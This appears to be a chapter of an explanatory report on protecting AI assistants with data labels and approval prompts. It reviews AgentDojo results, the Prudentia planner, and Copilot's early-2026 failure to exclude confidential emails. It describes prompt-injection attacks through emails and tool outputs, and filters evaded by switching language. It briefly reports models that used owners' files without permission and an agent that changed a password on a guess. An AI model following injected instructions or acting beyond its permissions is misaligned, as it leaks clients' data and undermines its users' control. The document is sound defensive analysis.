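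*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a February 2026 paper on the planner Prudentia, puts the loss at up to 30 percent on AgentDojo for systems of this kind, citing the FIDES and CaMeL papers. Some systems lose nearly as much from the checks alone. When Girrens and Wang switched on SPA's label checks, completion fell from 53 to 29 percent. The checks stopped about 53 percent of attempts, typically because a plan passed text from an untrusted tool to a tool that accepts only trusted input.

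*Environment Steering* (September 2026) reports the opposite. In its tests across several models, rules on data flow raised task success on AgentDojo by an average of 12.7 percent and cut successful attacks by 23.7 percent. Some of the gain in task success probably comes from keeping out hidden instructions, which can distract an unprotected agent from its work. For Kimi K2.5, which already did almost everything right, the rules stopped every attack but also blocked some safe actions. The system's rules are also looser. On another benchmark, some of them used a language model to recognise dangerous tool calls that were hard to describe as a pattern.

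AgentDojo may also make the rules look less useful than they are. *APPA* left the benchmark out of its evaluation because frontier models now resist its stock attacks without any defence, and because its tasks end too soon to show what an agent does after the software blocks a step. Testing such a model on the benchmark reveals the rules' drawbacks but hardly any of the protection they provide. Real attackers don't stick to stock attacks, though. The Prudentia researchers cite a 2025 study in which attackers who adapted their prompts got past more than a dozen defences that relied on training or detection.

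These figures are also of limited use to the advisory firm because they mostly measure the rule about trusted sources. Costa and colleagues hid data from the planner only if it was untrusted, regardless of whether it was confidential. Their policy also let trusted requests override the list of readers. A firm that has to keep Alder's plan from Omar can't allow that exception, and nobody has measured how removing it would affect performance on AgentDojo.

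### When the next step depends on the text

The losses in the table are largest in banking and office chat, where more than 40 percent of tasks are data-dependent. In many banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. Once the agent has read the file, its context is untrusted, so the software does not schedule the payment.

At the advisory firm, Birch's auditor might email Omar a list of documents she needs, and Omar might tell the assistant to send them. The assistant has to read the email to know which documents to send, but because the email comes from outside, the assistant isn't allowed to send anything after reading it. If an attacker had written the email, this restriction would have prevented a serious leak. The rule applies in both cases because an outsider's text decides which documents leave the firm.

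Relabelling can't fix this, because an accurate label would still mark the auditor's email as written by an outsider. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) repeats an earlier observation that many AgentDojo tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". When its researchers tested an agent on the benchmark's banking tasks and let a user vouch for the text, the agent could do those tasks again, with a limited loss of security.

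Other failures are ordinary mistakes. In one office-chat task, GPT-4o fetched a list of all channels even though the user had named the channel. The list was untrusted, so the software blocked everything that came next. In another task, the agent returned the wrong password-reset link because it couldn't distinguish a trusted sender from an untrusted one.

The completion rates also include some lucky guesses. In one task, the agent had to change the user's password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden, so the agent judged by the amounts alone, decided that a large one looked suspicious, and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success, and the agent had broken no rule, but a firm would not want its assistant to change passwords on a guess.

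### Asking a person to approve

When the software blocks an action, it can ask the user instead of ending the task. The Prudentia researchers argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because they required protected agents to finish without help but didn't count how often a person would have to supervise an unprotected one. Many products already ask before taking consequential actions. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, reads files freely but asks the user to approve most other actions.

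The researchers therefore count approvals. Their main measure is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most $k$ of them:

$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

With $k = 0$, the agent works alone. Another measure is the total number of approvals an agent needs across the tasks it completes. An unprotected agent needs approval for every consequential action, while a protected agent needs it only for actions that fail a check.

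Prudentia builds on FIDES but gives the planner more information. FIDES doesn't show the planner the rules it enforces, so the planner often attempts forbidden actions by accident. Prudentia shows the planner the rules for each tool and the current label of its own context. Before opening a variable, the planner must state why it needs to and list the actions it expects to take afterwards.

It can also ask the user to *endorse* a text, which means to vouch for it, so that the software treats it as trusted. Suppose an email contains ten jobs. Without endorsement, the agent reads the email, its context becomes untrusted, and the user has to approve all ten actions. With endorsement, the user approves the email once. The results with GPT-5 were:

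| Agent | Completed without approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The ordinary agent needed about three approvals for every four tasks it completed, and Prudentia needed about one for every ten. This is good evidence that label checks can save people work as well as cause it. Prudentia's 73 percent is close to the roughly 79 percent of AgentDojo tasks that have fixed steps, so there may be little left to gain on this benchmark without a person's help.

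The result depends heavily on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5 percent of tasks on its own, fewer than FIDES at 50.3 percent. Even with unlimited approvals, it completed 61.4 percent, while the ordinary agent completed 72.2 percent. The paper's claim that autonomy rises without loss of usefulness therefore holds for the reasoning models it tested but not for GPT-4o. The total number of approvals can also mislead because it covers only completed tasks. FIDES with GPT-4o needed only 7.8 approvals, partly because it failed many tasks that would have required them.

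On a second benchmark, WASP, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, while attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model and website. But the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither task requires reading anything untrusted.

All these results assume that the person approves the right things. The researchers count every harmful action as stopped because they assume someone would have noticed it. They acknowledge that people who see too many prompts start approving them without looking. Prudentia shows fewer prompts, which should help, but each approval can allow more actions. If Omar endorses a long email and misses the sentence an attacker added, the assistant may carry out every instruction in the email without asking again.

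Endorsing text also changes only how much it is trusted. The researchers decided against a matching button to lower a text's confidentiality, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on who receives it and why. Before the assistant can send Omar something based on Alder's plan, someone still has to approve that particular message.

The extra planning also costs money. With GPT-4o, Prudentia cost 4 to 6 US cents per task, about four to ten times as much as the ordinary agent with label checks, and took roughly twice as many turns. The researchers hadn't tried to reduce these costs. For most office work, the delay from the extra turns matters more than a few cents.

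### The confidential emails that Copilot summarised

In the tests so far, the rules worked as written. In early 2026, customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot found that one of theirs didn't.

Companies can use a *data loss prevention* policy to keep certain material out of Copilot. An administrator chooses sensitivity labels, such as Confidential, and the software should leave anything with those labels out of the text that Copilot processes. The policy doesn't stop people from opening the labeled emails. It is a form of withholding based on a document's label rather than on who is asking.

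The policy initially covered files. In a June 2025 notice to administrators, Microsoft (2025) announced that, starting that summer, the policy would also cover labelled emails, but only those sent on or after 1 January 2025. The policy does not cover anything without a label, because there is no label for it to detect.

On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails that the policy should have excluded. In an advisory dated 3 February (CW1226324), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes the advisory. Other folders appeared to be unaffected, but as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) points out, sent emails often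 quote the messages they reply to, so Copilot presumably picked up some incoming mail too. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February and later said it had updated the configuration for customers worldwide.

ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports a Microsoft spokesperson's statement that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. Users had written the emails themselves, and the emails were in their own folders. The company added that its access controls had remained intact, but that Copilot had not excluded protected content as intended.

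This answers the worry that Omar could have read Lee's mail. It doesn't address the policy's purpose, which is to keep some text away from the assistant even when the user may read it. Suppose Lee emails Dana about Alder's offer and labels the message Confidential. He then asks Copilot to summarise his week. Lee was allowed to see everything in the summary, so by Microsoft's measure nothing went wrong when Copilot wrote it. But the summary includes Alder's offer, and Lee may forward it to Omar without noticing, because he has no reason to think the summary is confidential.

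The two folders made this worse because Sent Items holds what a person has written to every client together, and Drafts holds what that person has decided not to send yet. A company also can't learn from Microsoft's assurance whether any of its staff passed such a summary on.

Copilot has applied label inheritance to the files it generates since July 2026, which gives companies a second safeguard if the exclusion fails again. Label inheritance wouldn't help if Lee read an answer in the chat window and repeated it in his own email.

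A company that had set up its policy correctly could not have prevented the fault. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* quotes Harry Mylonas, who works on governance at Amazon's cloud business, as saying that "your security is only as strong as the provider's latest code push". In *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*, Banerjee (2026) asked on Microsoft's help forum how vulnerable Microsoft's protections were. Vasil Michev, a volunteer moderator, replied that nothing can protect data from changes in the code, and that this applies well beyond Microsoft. Mylonas and Michev are right about any service that a company rents, even if someone has proved that the rule works as designed.

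### Wrong and missing labels

A rule can also fail because the labels are wrong, even if the software works perfectly. The AgentDojo results provide little evidence about this, because the benchmark has no labels and Costa and colleagues had to add them. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. That gives a clear baseline, but a firm doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The researchers also note that they took an email's readers from its address lines, although people may have shared it more widely since.

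Someone has to set up labeling for every tool an agent uses. Microsoft's article describes an experimental gateway that adds labels to existing tools. For each tool, a programmer has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that passes labels from inputs to results, and choose or write a policy. In GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, label checks are an experimental option that doesn't yet cover every tool.

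Simple defaults save effort but introduce errors. GitHub's connector labels everything from a public repository as public and untrusted, and everything from a private one as private and trusted. If an employee pastes a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the software will treat the stranger's text as trusted.

Liu and colleagues found in their October 2026 survey that claims of zero leakage almost always rest on fragile assumptions, such as perfectly clean permission data. They cite an experiment on systems that combine ordinary search with a graph of linked documents. The defences remained vulnerable when the researchers randomly corrupted 5 to 10 percent of the documents' labels. The survey doesn't report how much leaked.

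A rough calculation suggests why so few errors matter. Suppose 5 percent of the documents that Omar may not read carry a label that lets him in, and his question closely matches ten of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

With 10 percent of the labels wrong, it is 65 percent. Real errors won't be independent, because people tend to mislabel a whole folder at once. That would make leaks less frequent but larger. Labels that are too strict hide documents from people who need them. Staff are more likely to report these errors, because a missing file is easier to notice than an extra one.

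Software can try to recognise confidential material without labels, by its content or by what the user asks for. The survey cites a filter of this kind for company projects. When users didn't name the project in their question, its recall fell to 74.35 percent, so it missed about a quarter of the cases it should have caught. At the firm, such a filter might stop "What is Alder offering for Birch?" but allow "What's the latest on the deal Dana is working on?"

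Rules can also push people towards tools that the rules don't cover. According to a report by the security company Netskope, cited by ITPro, almost a third of workers secretly use AI at work. The figure doesn't show that blocked requests are the reason. But if the firm's assistant keeps refusing to send a profit figure that Omar is allowed to read, Lee may eventually paste the accounts into a chatbot that has no labels.

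### A broken rule or a fallible judgement

Supporters of trained judgement can fairly say that a rule which fails without warning is no better than a model with a known error rate. Suppose 1,000 requests could each reveal Alder's plan. A model that errs on 2 percent of them would leak it about 20 times. A rule with a 2 percent chance of being broken would also average 20 leaks, but there is a 98 percent chance that it never leaks the plan and a 2 percent chance that it leaks it all 1,000 times.

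A single test will reveal a rule that fails on every request, but the firm would need about 149 tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one error from a model that errs 2 percent of the time. A programmer who finds the broken rule can repair it completely, while further training usually just lowers the model's error rate. And an attacker can't get past a working rule by trying again.

The Copilot fault affected only two folders, so an administrator who tested the policy with a labelled email in the Inbox would have seen it work. A policy that looks like one rule may be enforced by many pieces of code, and a test checks only the pieces it runs.

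The model's error rate is also less well known than it sounds. Liu and colleagues cite a filter that used a model to recognise attempts to extract documents. It blocked the attempts in English but missed 7.5 percent in Arabic and 17.5 percent in Swahili, and an attacker can choose the language. Of the 118 studies in the survey, 72 reported results without any measure of uncertainty, and almost all the researchers had tested their own defences. A rate from such a study applies to one set of test questions, and later fine-tuning can change it, as happened to the models that learned to use their owner's files without asking.

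The firm should therefore consider how much harm a mistake would do. A leak of Alder's offer price could ruin the bid, so a fixed rule is justified even if it blocks some requests. Most mistakes with Dana's calendar would only be embarrassing, so the firm can reasonably accept a model's errors there.

The firm can also use both the rule and the model to protect the plan. If each failed 2 percent of the time, independently of the other, both would fail together 0.04 percent of the time. But their failures are independent only if they rely on different information. The rule relies on labels, so if the firm also tells the model to protect whatever is labelled Confidential, one missing label makes both fail. The model's instructions should instead describe the kind of information the firm protects, without including the offer price itself. After each update, the firm can test for failures by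 placing an invented labelled document in every folder the assistant searches, then asking the assistant about it.
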